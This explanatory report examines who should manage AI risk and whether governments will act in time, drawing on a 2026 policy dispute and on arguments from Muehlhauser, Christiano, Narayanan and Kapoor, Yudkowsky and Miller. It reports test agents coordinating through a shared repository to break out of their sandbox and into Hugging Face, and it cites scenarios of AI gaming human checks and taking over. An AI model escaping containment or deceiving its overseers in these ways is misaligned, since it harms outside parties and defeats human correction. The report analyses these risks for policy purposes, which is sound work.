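# Who should manage the risks of AI, and can governments be expected to do it?

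## The question, and what it means to be responsible

Companies are building artificial intelligence that could do severe harm, and people disagree about who should prevent it. In the autumn of 2026 they asked for legal limits on their own work, and the president of the United States declined to set any. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in an essay that companies must slow the improvement of their models, and called on governments to require outside evaluators at every leading firm. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed within hours. On 29 September President Donald Trump told reporters that the companies "have to self-police", and company leaders signed a voluntary accord with him (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Amodei renewed his appeal on 30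 November with an outline for a statute. No new law had passed in the eleven weeks since his September essay (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

Who ought to manage the risks of AI is a question about duty and right, which is separate from a forecast of whether governments are likely to manage them well. A person can believe that governments ought to do the job and still expect them to do it badly or late. Amodei, for example, wants Congress to legislate, but in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he likened political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello.

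### Frontier AI and AI risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the companies that build them. "General-purpose" means that one model can write software, summarise a contract and plan an experiment. The frontier moves quickly. Amodei says that in about four years models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. Few firms can keep up. In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* put the number of frontier developers at roughly five. Their models increasingly work as agents, programs that pursue a goal through many steps without a person approving each one.

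AI risk is the chance of severe, widespread harm from advanced AI, through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Misuse includes using a model to attack computer networks or make a biological weapon. In an accident, a system does damage that nobody intended. Loss of control is worse than an ordinary accident because the people in charge can no longer correct or stop the system. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) lists loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and serious economic disruption as risks. Economic disruption is somewhat different, since AI could put many people out of work while doing exactly what its owners want.

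People disagree widely about the size of the risk. Amodei has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at one in four, according to the Associated Press in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), while Trump has mostly dismissed the alarm. But the risk is not fixed. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei objects to picturing AI as a roll of dice with a set probability of disaster, because he thinks the odds depend on how carefully developers train and test their models and on what societies require of them. If nobody could change the odds, there would be little point in asking who is responsible for managing the risk.

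### Four senses of "responsible"

Being responsible for AI risk can mean having caused it, having legal authority over it, being able to reduce it, or having the public's consent to make decisions about it. In small matters, one party often fits all four descriptions. For example, a town council that runs the waterworks and lets the water go bad has caused the problem, has legal authority over the pipes, can send someone to fix them, and was elected to make such decisions.

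With frontier AI, it is rarely so clear who is responsible. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased model could exploit software flaws. According to *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* in The American Conservative, the company's agents began to communicate through a software repository that their closed-off test environments shared, and together they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code.

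If "responsible" means having caused the break-in, the obvious answer is OpenAI, which built the model, set the task and ran the test. The blame can also be placed on a few people within the company. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, relayed a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Amodei thinks it a mistake to treat the break-in as one company's failure, because milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, and because commercial competition pushes every firm to hurry. On that account, OpenAI's rivals also helped cause it.

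Other people held the legal authority. Congress could have passed a binding rule on such tests but had not. The Trump administration introduced a security review for new models in early August, but made it voluntary. The European Union had some authority, because its AI Act requires companies that provide frontier models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. But the reach of that law is uncertain. The Institute for Law & AI, in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the duty depends on a single definition, and suggests that doubt about its scope may partly explain why OpenAI did not report a different incident in May 2026.

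The companies also have some ability to manage the risks. OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test or sealed the test environment properly, and no official could have done either. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers, makes a more general version of this argument. In a post quoted at length in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they are the frontier, so they can slow it down without anyone's permission. Amodei replies that only a law can make every company comply. Both men have a point, because a company can cut the risk from its own models immediately, but it has no power over its competitors' models and loses ground by holding back. The Business Times reported in *‘Beyond our control’* that when Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks, Amodei called the delay very substantial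 in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The remaining consideration is consent. No electorate chose OpenAI's managers, however well they understand their models. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raises this objection against Amodei and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. Amodei himself writes that society must have a say. Elected officials have a better claim to consent, but people who voted for a president or a senator may not have been thinking about AI. The harm also reaches people who have no vote in American elections. Another of the 2026 incidents, for example, was a breach of an Australian government health portal.

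Much of the autumn's quarrel came from people using one word for these different things. Sacks was talking about ability and Karpf about consent, while Amodei, in his November essay, asked for someone to use legal authority. The White House accord has the same ambiguity. Its signers declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as printed in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). That gives each company a duty towards its own models but gives nobody a duty to deal with the combined risk from all of them.

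Political theorists speak of the problem of many hands: when many people share a duty, each may reasonably think that someone else should act next, and the duty goes undone even though no one was lazy or dishonest. This happens on a small scale in Congress, where AI falls under several committees because it affects national security, jobs, energy and consumer protection. Those committees rarely act together, as The Straits Times noted in *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. The standoff between government and companies is a larger example. The president left safety to the companies, several company leaders said they needed government to act, and the House of Representatives, back from recess in mid-September, had four working days before its members left to campaign. Amodei advised every frontier company to behave as if the Hugging Face break-in had happened to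 it. This is one way around the problem, at least among companies, because it gives each firm the whole duty instead of a share.

### The candidates

The parties who might manage AI risk are company leaders, researchers, legislators, heads of government and their regulators, courts, international bodies and the public.

Company leaders decide what to train and when to release it, and they can act overnight. In late September OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, though no law required it to. Leaders also answer to investors, and Anthropic has had public shareholders since November. Researchers inside the companies are often the first to see that something is wrong, but they mainly have knowledge and the freedom to leave. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, quit on 8 September and accused both of "gambling with our lives". A resignation can start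 a national argument, as Coxon's did, but it can't compel anyone to act.

Legislators can make binding rules, which a court or agency can enforce. Under self-regulation, companies set and enforce their own safety rules, with no legal penalty for breaking them. A bipartisan House bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle those systems or shut them down. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, says Congress has an obligation to legislate because technology billionaires cannot reliably police themselves. Heads of government and regulators carry out legislatures' decisions. They can often move faster than a legislature, but only within the powers it has given them.

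Courts mostly act after the harm is done. Sacks considers them a serious check already, since a company whose product enabled a very damaging cyberattack would face enormous liability claims. That is plausible for a hacked business that can put a figure on its losses, but less so for the worst outcomes people fear from AI, which no award of damages could repair.

International bodies have a role because a model built in one country can do harm in another. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, has called for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the call. Any body that came out of such a pact would have only the powers that states chose to give it. The public can vote, protest and refuse to buy. Local opposition to data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs, already comes from both American parties.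 But ordinary citizens cannot inspect a model, so they must rely on someone who can.

In this report, "policymakers" means legislators, heads of government, ministers and the officials who make and apply public rules. "Elites" means the small group whose decisions shape the outcome: policymakers, company leaders and leading scientists.

### Timing, capacity and capture

How well policymakers do depends partly on when they act. A warning shot is a visible incident, short of catastrophe, that shows a danger is real. The Hugging Face break-in fits this definition. It hurt no one and cost little, but Amodei believes a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could have done catastrophic damage.

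Warning shots matter because of the Collingridge dilemma, named after the British scholar David Collingridge. A technology is easy to steer before anyone knows its effects and hard to steer afterwards. In 2023, Amodei argues, a slowdown would have made little sense because researchers could have learned little from such weak models about controlling stronger ones, whereas by September 2026 companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI infrastructure and the spending was lifting the American economy and stock market. An early enough warning shot would ease the dilemma by revealing the effects while it was still easy to change course.

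Besides acting in time, a government must be able to carry out its decision. State capacity is the staff, expertise, money, legal power and access that let it do so. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposed framework under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing agency, would have to evaluate each frontier model before release. Developers could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline, so the requirement would work only if the agency had the people and tools to finish its evaluations on time.

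A capable government can also fail through regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the firms they are meant to restrain. Sacks argues that Amodei's plan would lead to this, because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of audits and evaluators and small ones cannot. A rule too vague to enforce may serve an industry just as well as a strict one.

### Muehlhauser's question

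The forecasting half of the question, whether governments can be expected to manage the risks, is more than a decade older than the frontier companies' current dispute. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, asked whether the world's elites would navigate the creation of AI "just fine". He meant AI at or above the human level, and he meant without the special efforts that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thought necessary. That condition made the question practical, because if presidents and chief executives were going to handle AI competently when the time came, a small institute could spend its time on something else. Muehlhauser sketched considerations on both sides. A follow-up, *Elites and AI*, gave his answer at the time as "probably not" and called for more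 investigation.

"Just fine" is a vague standard. It might require only that humanity avoid a catastrophe, or also that the gains and losses from AI be shared fairly. An outcome that suits elites may not suit everyone else. "Elites" is also vague, because it includes both heads of state and heads of companies. One reader of the follow-up replaced the word with "government" and wondered whether that was a good change. It alters the question, because if companies behaved well and governments did nothing, elites could be said to have succeeded even though governments had failed.

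A forecast about governments has to cover both their willingness and their ability to act. PBS News, in *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), described the events of September as a test of both in Washington. There was very little to go on when Muehlhauser first asked the question. Muehlhauser (2014), in *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, could not yet tell whether the study of AI risk was where research on chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, had been in 1980, or where climate science had been in 1975. The ozone problem proved easier than pessimists feared. In climate science in 1975, a few scientists were assembling the first evidence and there was no consensus.

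## The case that leaders will act once the danger is visible

Muehlhauser doubted in 2013 that the world's elites would handle AI well, but for the sake of argument he set out a case that they would. Its structure came from Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies catastrophic risks, though Muehlhauser noted that Shulman did not necessarily endorse the details.

This "argument for hope" has three steps. Visible signals will come before AI at or above the human level. Elites who see the signals will take safety measures. If they do, the outcome will be fine.

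### Signals, measures and sufficiency

One reason to expect visible signals before human-level AI arrives is that AI research tends to advance gradually. A new idea often needs years of small adjustments before it works well, and performance in vision, speech, games, compression and robotics had mostly improved smoothly. News that a machine had matched people at some task would change minds, and such news should come more often as AI approached the human level. Observers could also track the ability of AI systems to improve themselves. That ability is probably about as hard to build as human-level AI, so it is unlikely to appear early and surprise everyone. Muehlhauser still put the chance that AI would arrive without visible signals at more than 10%.

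Events since then, such as the Hugging Face break-in, have supported the optimists on this step. But the next danger may come without warning, especially if an AI system conceals what it is doing.

The evidence is mixed on whether warning signs lead governments to take safety measures. Governments have acted effectively against the risk from asteroids and spent heavily on climate change. Self-interest should also push leaders to act on AI, because even a leader who cares only about family and country loses if AI escapes control, whereas much of the damage from climate change falls on other people. Muehlhauser objected that elites often fail to take effective action despite plenty of warning, and he also used climate change as an example. Both sides can cite it because "safety measures" is a loose phrase that covers heavy spending on a problem, whether or not the spending solves it.

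The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the measures would be enough, and Muehlhauser himself expected them to fall short. The argument is that leaders would not have to understand AI themselves, because they could find the best experts by simple signs such as Nobel prizes. The easiest AI designs to build might also let people easily adjust how readily the AI acts. Early AI systems could help researchers make later ones safe, and rival countries might manage to avoid an arms race. All of this is possible, but Muehlhauser's sketch gave little reason to think it likely. A Nobel prize, for instance, helps a president find eminent scientists but does not show which of them is right when they disagree.

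### Multiplying the steps

Muehlhauser conceded that the argument, as stated, is not deductively valid. One trouble is that a chain of likely steps can have an unlikely end. Suppose the chance of visible signals is 0.9, the chance of safety measures given those signals is 0.7, and the chance of a good outcome given those measures is 0.5. These values are only illustrations, though 0.9 is about the most that Muehlhauser's doubt about signals would allow. The chance that all three steps hold is

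0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.315.

Each step on this route to success is at least 50% likely, but the probability that all of them happen is less than one in three. The table lists each step with Muehlhauser's objection to it and shows what the combined probability would be if that step alone were certain.

| Step | Muehlhauser's objection | Illustrative value | Product if this step were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
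| Signals appear | More than a 10% chance that they do not | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| Elites take measures, given signals | Elites often fail to act effectively despite warning | 0.7 | 0.45 |
| The outcome is fine, given measures | The measures will probably fall short | 0.5 | 0.63 |

With these values, sufficiency matters most because its value is the lowest and so has the most room to rise. Measures that were sure to work would double the product, while perfect warning would raise it by only 3.5 percentage points. The same proportional change has the same effect at every step, so halving any value halves the product. But sufficiency is also the step people know least about. If its true value could lie anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, the product could lie anywhere from about 0.13 to 0.50.

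The chance that AI turns out well is higher than 0.315, because that figure leaves out good outcomes that don't depend on leaders acting. In this example, there is a 0.10 chance that no signals appear and a 0.27 chance that signals appear but leaders do nothing. Some of those cases could still end well, because the danger might prove smaller than people feared or engineers might solve the problem without leaders' help. If 30% of them did, the total chance of a good outcome would rise by 0.11, to about 0.43. That total is the better guide to how much to worry, while 0.315 is more useful for deciding how far to rely on leaders.

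### Incentives that might keep pace

Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what people intend, offered a reason to raise the figure for sufficiency. *Elites and AI* quotes his scenario, in which it becomes fairly clear, perhaps years ahead, that AI able to compete with humans across the board is coming. Researchers shift to more relevant work, and governments grow more concerned. Before people face a very hard problem in controlling AI, they will have faced a slightly easier one with slightly less at stake, so they can learn from the mistakes they survive.

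Christiano thought economic incentives would drive much of the effort to keep AI under control. A machine that does not do what its owner wants is worth less to the owner, so while control is unsatisfactory, the incentive to improve it is comparable to the incentive to make AI more capable. If control gets much worse, the incentive to fix it becomes very strong. Christiano compared this to a control system in robotics, which measures an error and corrects it, as a thermostat does.

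The market corrects only the faults that somebody notices, and Christiano's own later work describes how people might fail to notice. In one scenario, which the economist Robin Hanson quotes in order to dispute it in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, AI systems that seek influence would game whatever standard people applied to them, so their behaviour would look good when someone checked it. Humans could then lose control quickly, once so much depended on automation that they could not recover from many systems failing together.

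In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Christiano said that people might be unable to take work back from AI even if they were worried about it. If nothing else is nearly as efficient, nobody has a good way to opt out alone, and opting out together could be "a very hard coordination problem". In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he argued that AI systems will probably be able to take over unless people deliberately change how they deploy them.

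These statements are gloomier than the earlier ones, but they do not reverse them. Christiano discussed what could go wrong when presenting the original scenario, and already thought humans were very unlikely to keep control of the economy once machines did nearly all the work. But the emphasis has shifted from expecting ordinary incentives to keep AI under control to stressing the need for deliberate and coordinated effort.

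Jonah Sinick, a former researcher at the charity evaluator GiveWell, was optimistic about leaders because an AI catastrophe would harm people alive today, which gives even leaders with no interest in future generations a reason to prevent one. Anna Salamon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute similarly argued that nobody profits if AI gets out of control and kills everyone. That is a strong reason to avoid certain disaster, but a weaker one when a company or country sees a small chance of disaster and a large private gain, because it would keep the gain while everyone shares the risk.

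Sinick also thought that the most powerful people tend to be the most rational, and that information about AI's dangers would keep spreading. He expected scientists to persuade policy advisers, who would persuade political leaders. One reader objected that power is mainly evidence of skill at gaining power, and that a leader who thinks people can simply unplug a dangerous AI will not be alarmed. By the autumn of 2026, information had spread much as Sinick predicted, but leaders such as Burnham and Trump had drawn opposite conclusions from it.

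Sinick expected people to check more carefully for risks as time went on. A reply to him compared two such checks. Scientists at Los Alamos seemed to have investigated with real curiosity whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, whereas a much later safety review of a particle collider read like public relations. Two cases cannot establish a trend, but they suggest that checks do not always become more honest as people do more of them.

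Even if Sinick was right about leaders, AI could still be very dangerous. He claimed that elites would do about as well as anyone could, but allowed that this might not be enough. They might correctly see that AI would cause extinction, hold it back for thousands of years, and then fail. His argument is therefore a reason to think leaders are more likely to take measures, but a much weaker reason to think those measures will be enough.

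### Sleepwalk bias

Some pessimism about leaders may come from a common forecasting mistake. Schubert (2016) argued in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* that people often underestimate how much others will do to avoid a disaster. Karl Marx, for example, predicted that the ruling classes would not act to avert a bloody revolution. Forecasts of disaster from the "millennium bug" in computers also left out much of the work people would do to prevent it.

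Schubert gave two causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it, and people confuse predictions with warnings. A warning describes what will happen if nobody acts, and somebody usually does. Forecasters may prefer to predict disaster outright because a prediction alarms people more than a warning. If it alarms them enough, they prevent the disaster and the prediction turns out false.

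This gives some reason to be less worried, but Schubert accepted that stronger reasons on the other side could outweigh it. After readers brought up the First World War and the 2008 financial crisis, he listed conditions under which people do sleepwalk into disaster. The disaster may come too fast, be hard to observe, or fail to hold voters' attention. Conflict or free-riding may prevent cooperation, and the technical problem may be harder than expected. Schubert named human-level AI as a possible example of a danger that is hard to observe. The commercial race that Amodei describes fits the condition about conflict, so the theory offers little reassurance about AI.

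No one knows how common the bias is, either. Schubert and his readers traded examples, and one of them suggested settling the question by checking how a representative sample of predictions turned out. If correcting for the bias raised the chance of measures from 0.7 to 0.85, the illustrative product would rise from 0.315 to about 0.38. Schubert also warned that optimistic predictions can be self-defeating, because people who expect a disaster to be averted may stop working to avert it.

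Barnett (2023) argued in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* that many stories about AI disaster rest on "the assumption of an inattentive humanity". He thought the events of 2023 had already shown this assumption to be false. The United States had issued an executive order on AI and Britain had held a summit on AI safety while AI was still relatively harmless. Their timing suggested that advances in language models had prompted them more than any campaign had. Because AI would improve noticeably over years, he expected governments to see its failures, take expert advice and tighten the rules as they went.

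Barnett turned this into a testable forecast, giving a 60 to 90% chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt safety rules with sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models. For example, the rules might require developers to test a model in a simulated environment or use a second model as a lie detector. The voluntary review and accord of 2026 fall well short of such rules, but the forecast has eight years left.

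Barnett was less confident that such rules would work. Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act in 1998 with strong support from both parties, and it banned people from bypassing digital locks even when they infringed no copyright. Some critics say the ban discouraged research into cryptography and so made computer systems less secure. Barnett therefore worried more about hasty, badly made AI rules than about having none. By April 2024, in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, he described himself as more optimistic about AI than most of his peers in the effective altruism movement, and less likely to support heavy regulation. This view concerns which rules are desirable, so it is compatible with his forecast that rules will come.

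### Institutions that have time to adapt

Leaders might not need to respond to an alarm if AI changes society slowly enough for ordinary institutions to keep up. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, took this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they meant comparable to electricity or the internet. They stressed in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that the word does not mean mundane or predictable.

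"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between progress in AI methods, the making of useful products, and the spread of those products through the economy. Methods can advance greatly in a year, but organisations take much longer to change how they work, and the paper argues that most benefits and harms arise when organisations put AI to use. Factory owners, for example, got little from electricity until they had redesigned their factories around it, which took decades.

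Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most of the systems still used decades-old statistical techniques. Safety was a major reason, because complex models fail in ways their makers do not foresee. One tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Even outside such sensitive fields, people tried AI before they used it heavily. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for no more than 3.5% of working hours.

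If this pattern holds, the warnings will be many small failures in particular industries, which institutions can respond to one at a time while the stakes are still limited. Companies may neglect safety to compete, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard that as an old problem with a known remedy: rules that make companies bear the cost of their accidents. They also want governments to build resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. They oppose trying to restrict who can have powerful AI, because everyone would then depend on the same few models and companies.

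They would object to the calculation above. They think AI has no useful reference class (a set of past cases similar enough to supply a probability), so estimates of its risk are personal judgments that can differ by orders of magnitude. That is a good reason not to treat 0.315 as a forecast, but once a person has chosen values, the arithmetic still shows which step affects the result most.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged cases that do not fit their optimism. Regulators were slow to act on social media, partly because it is much harder to prove that a product caused a particular social harm than to trace the cause of a car crash. People might also adopt some new use of AI too quickly for regulators to intervene. The essay leaves out military AI, where competition between countries may be strongest.

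### Replies, and what the two camps now agree on

The most detailed reply came from the AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly takes over AI research. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, they argued that the boldest users, not the most cautious, determine how quickly AI is adopted. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but in one study 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT in clinical decisions, often with little involvement from their institutions. In another survey, 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week.

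Their more serious objection is that AI companies are lightly regulated and can put their newest models to work on AI research immediately. If the danger builds up inside those companies, slow adoption by hospitals and factories won't protect anyone. The Hugging Face break-in supports this objection because it shows that AI can cause harm outside a company before the company releases it. It doesn't show that a catastrophe could begin the same way.

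The two camps also disagree about how to treat uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor call the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI acting against its developers' intentions speculative, because further research might show that the true risk is zero. The AI Futures Project argued that being very unsure whether something is dangerous is no reason to act as if it were safe. They gave the example of early March 2020, when some people thought it too speculative to worry that Covid would become a pandemic. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a further reply, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, but that would not show whether the essay is right.

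Late in 2025 the two sides published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in the magazine Asterisk. They agreed that AI is broadly a normal technology until it reaches "strong AGI", meaning systems that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans. They also agreed that if companies built and deployed such systems within a decade, nothing about the result would be normal. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor did not expect it soon, because they thought building it would require slow feedback from real-world use.

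So the optimism about institutions is justified only if the forecast about the technology is right. Even so, both camps supported mandatory disclosure of safety measures, regular independent audits and more technical expertise in government. In the joint statement, even people who expect institutions to cope ask governments to prepare in case they don't have decades to do so.

According to a comment on the forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. In a July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) still called the normal technology framework correct and useful "unless and until" there is a sharp break with the past, such as AI systems automating AI research. He took that possibility seriously but was not very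 worried about it.

The latest statement came on 10 November, when Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation called STABL in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They still expect the pace of human and organisational change to limit how quickly AI has effects. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced, which suggested that the agents could not yet carry out open-ended AI research. But they now write that adapting to advanced AI will require "dramatic institutional change". In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor had said that keeping control of AI did not require drastic policy interventions. The two claims are compatible, because society could need deep reforms to adapt to AI even if people can control it without drastic policy interventions. Kapoor and colleagues describe existing institutions as an important source of stability,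 but say they need serious reform. On that view, slow change gives policymakers time to prepare, but the outcome also depends on whether they use that time.

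## The case that governments will act too late or too weakly

Many people who study AI risk expect policymakers to fall short, for different reasons. A government might act too late to help. Its institutions might work so badly that an early warning would change nothing. Or it might be alert and competent but still rush AI development because a rival country is doing so. Pessimists often conflate these problems, but earlier warning would address only the first, and better officials might still be in a race.

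### Acting too late

Leaders can act too late without ignoring the danger or being reckless, because methods for controlling AI can look adequate until they fail. *Elites and AI* quotes a forecast by the cryptographer Wei Dai in which AI improves steadily, work on controlling it seems to go well, and nobody builds a harmful system on purpose. Dai still thought some AI would probably become intelligent enough to escape control sooner or later. Elites might then begin "a last-minute scramble" to slow AI down and find control methods that work on stronger systems, probably too late to matter.

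Bill Joy, who co-founded Sun Microsystems, also worried about waiting too long. He recalled Churchill's quip that Americans always do the right thing after examining every alternative, and warned that with genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, they might have lost the chance by then.

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) tried to explain why people wait, beginning with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. They had students fill out a questionnaire in a room, then let smoke in. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, while those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. Of eight groups of three students, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. People try to look calm while they check how others are reacting, so everyone sees others who look calm.

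A fire alarm solves this problem, even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work humans can, would have no such alarm because people could always explain away the signs. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, people learned a little about progress in AI but more about how easy chess was to automate.

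Yudkowsky also did not expect experts to raise the alarm. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw one. Yudkowsky argued that people say "fifty years" because they can't see how to do the thing, and that this feels much the same whether the breakthrough is fifty years off or two. He did not claim that they are always wrong.

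Yudkowsky also cited a survey in which AI researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. Other respondents, who were asked about automating every occupation, gave a figure of 121 years. He took the gap as a sign that people were giving numbers they had no way to estimate. One reader replied that the second group had first estimated when several particular jobs would be automated, which may have pushed their last answer later.

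Events have partly contradicted the essay. Yudkowsky expected the fear of looking foolish to last almost until AGI arrived, but in 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement calling the reduction of extinction risk from AI a global priority. He thought any public panic would focus on relatively trivial dangers, but the alarm of autumn 2026 was about loss of control. He was right that people would keep disputing the signs of approaching AGI. He predicted that sceptics would point out that no AI could write computer science papers or hold a truly sensible conversation. AI systems now do both, and people still disagree about what that means.

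Another reader noticed that people obey fire alarms partly because schools drill them to. Governments could similarly decide in advance how to respond to a particular warning sign. They would have to agree on the sign while the danger was still disputed, but that may be easier than agreeing in the middle of a crisis.

Amodei attributes governments' lateness mainly to slow legislatures. In his June 2026 essay likening political institutions to Treebeard, he wrote that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI can go from "an amusing toy" to what he calls a country of geniuses in a datacenter. He granted that legislatures often have good reason to be slow, since governments usually should not use their grave powers hastily.

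Slow legislation is only part of Amodei's explanation. A few years ago, AI's abilities made it look like the latest consumer app, and even willing policymakers would have struggled to write good rules because nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take. Amodei thinks a law written in 2023 or 2024 would have had a high risk of imposing pointless requirements while missing the main dangers. He and other advocates therefore asked for measures that kept options open, such as disclosure rules. By June he considered the evidence undeniable, and he worried that even the steps governments were starting to take were at least a year behind the technology.

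Waiting for better evidence can turn into a habit. Yudkowsky noticed that people who planned to donate to his institute "next year" had often put it off again a year later, and he expected people to postpone work on AI safety in the same way. Amodei is a counterexample, since he asked for binding rules once he thought the evidence was strong enough. But lawmakers who wait as he did must still spend years passing the law, and by then the models it governs will be years newer than the ones they had in mind.

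### Institutions that fail at what everyone wants

Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* gives reasons to think that governments might fail even if the warning came early and everyone accepted it. The book is about how to guess where a society will do badly at something people widely want. In an efficient market, bargains are hard to find because anyone who spots one buys it. Elsewhere, an obvious improvement can go unmade for years because nobody who notices it would gain by making it.

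Yudkowsky sorts the causes into three groups. Sometimes the person who decides is not the person who benefits. A senator who delays a popular AI product to prevent a disaster will take the blame for the delay, while the people who escaped harm will never know it. Sometimes decision-makers can't get reliable information from those who have it, as when two eminent researchers give a minister opposite advice. Yudkowsky puts the most stress on bad Nash equilibria, in which nobody can do better by changing course alone, though everyone would be better off if they all changed together.

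The book uses venture capital as a simpler version of politics. Early investors need later investors to fund the company too, so a good company can fail to raise money because each investor expects the others to stay away. Voters likewise avoid candidates they think cannot win. A strict AI law could stay off the agenda for the same reason, even if most legislators privately favoured it.

This theory is better at explaining failures than at predicting them. In the chapter *Living in an Inadequate World*, Yudkowsky says that people seldom need it to see that something is broken. They can learn about the state of American health care from their friends, without studying microeconomics. He thinks the theory mainly helps people who refuse to believe in a failure they can plainly see. But governments with the same incentives also do some things well, and the theory alone isn't enough to predict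 whether managing AI will be one of them.

In his essay on fire alarms, Yudkowsky makes a forecast that he calls the "law of continued failure". He argues that a country that protects every bank account with a nine-digit number will not change its ways after a hundred million of those numbers leak, because a country competent enough to learn from the leak would not have relied on them in the first place. It is reasonable to hope that an organisation will fix its problems after the next shock only if it already does most things well.

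If that is true, warning shots help much less than optimists think. But it is a rule of thumb, and applying it requires judging whether a government is failing massively or only in one or two respects. Yudkowsky judged that governments were failing massively in their handling of AI. Someone who thinks they are failing in only one or two respects can accept the whole argument and still expect the next incident to help.

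### Rivalry between states

James Miller, an economist at Smith College, described a problem that even well-run governments could fail to solve. In his book *Singularity Rising*, which *Elites and AI* quotes, the first nation to build an obedient superhuman AI gains control of everything and can shut down its rivals' projects. Miller imagined that the American and Chinese militaries could each develop such an AI slowly or quickly, and that going slowly would make the AI less likely to destroy humanity. The two countries might agree to go slowly, but each would then be tempted to speed up and win. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

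Miller's passage has no numbers, but some made-up ones show how the trap works. Say that winning the race is worth 100 to a country, losing it to the rival is worth 20, and a disaster is worth 0 to both. If both go slowly, they have even odds of winning and there is a 5% chance of disaster. If only one goes fast, it wins 90% of the time, and the chance of disaster is 20%. If both go fast, the odds of winning are even again, but the chance of disaster is 35%. Each country's expected value is the chance of avoiding disaster multiplied by the average value of the race:

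- Both slow: 0.95 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20) = 57 each.
- One fast, for the fast country: 0.80 × (0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20) = 73.6.
- One fast, for the slow country: 0.80 × (0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 20) = 22.4.
- Both fast: 0.65 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20) = 39 each.

| Value to one country | Rival goes slowly | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| It goes slowly | 57 | 22.4 |
| It goes fast | 73.6 | 39 |

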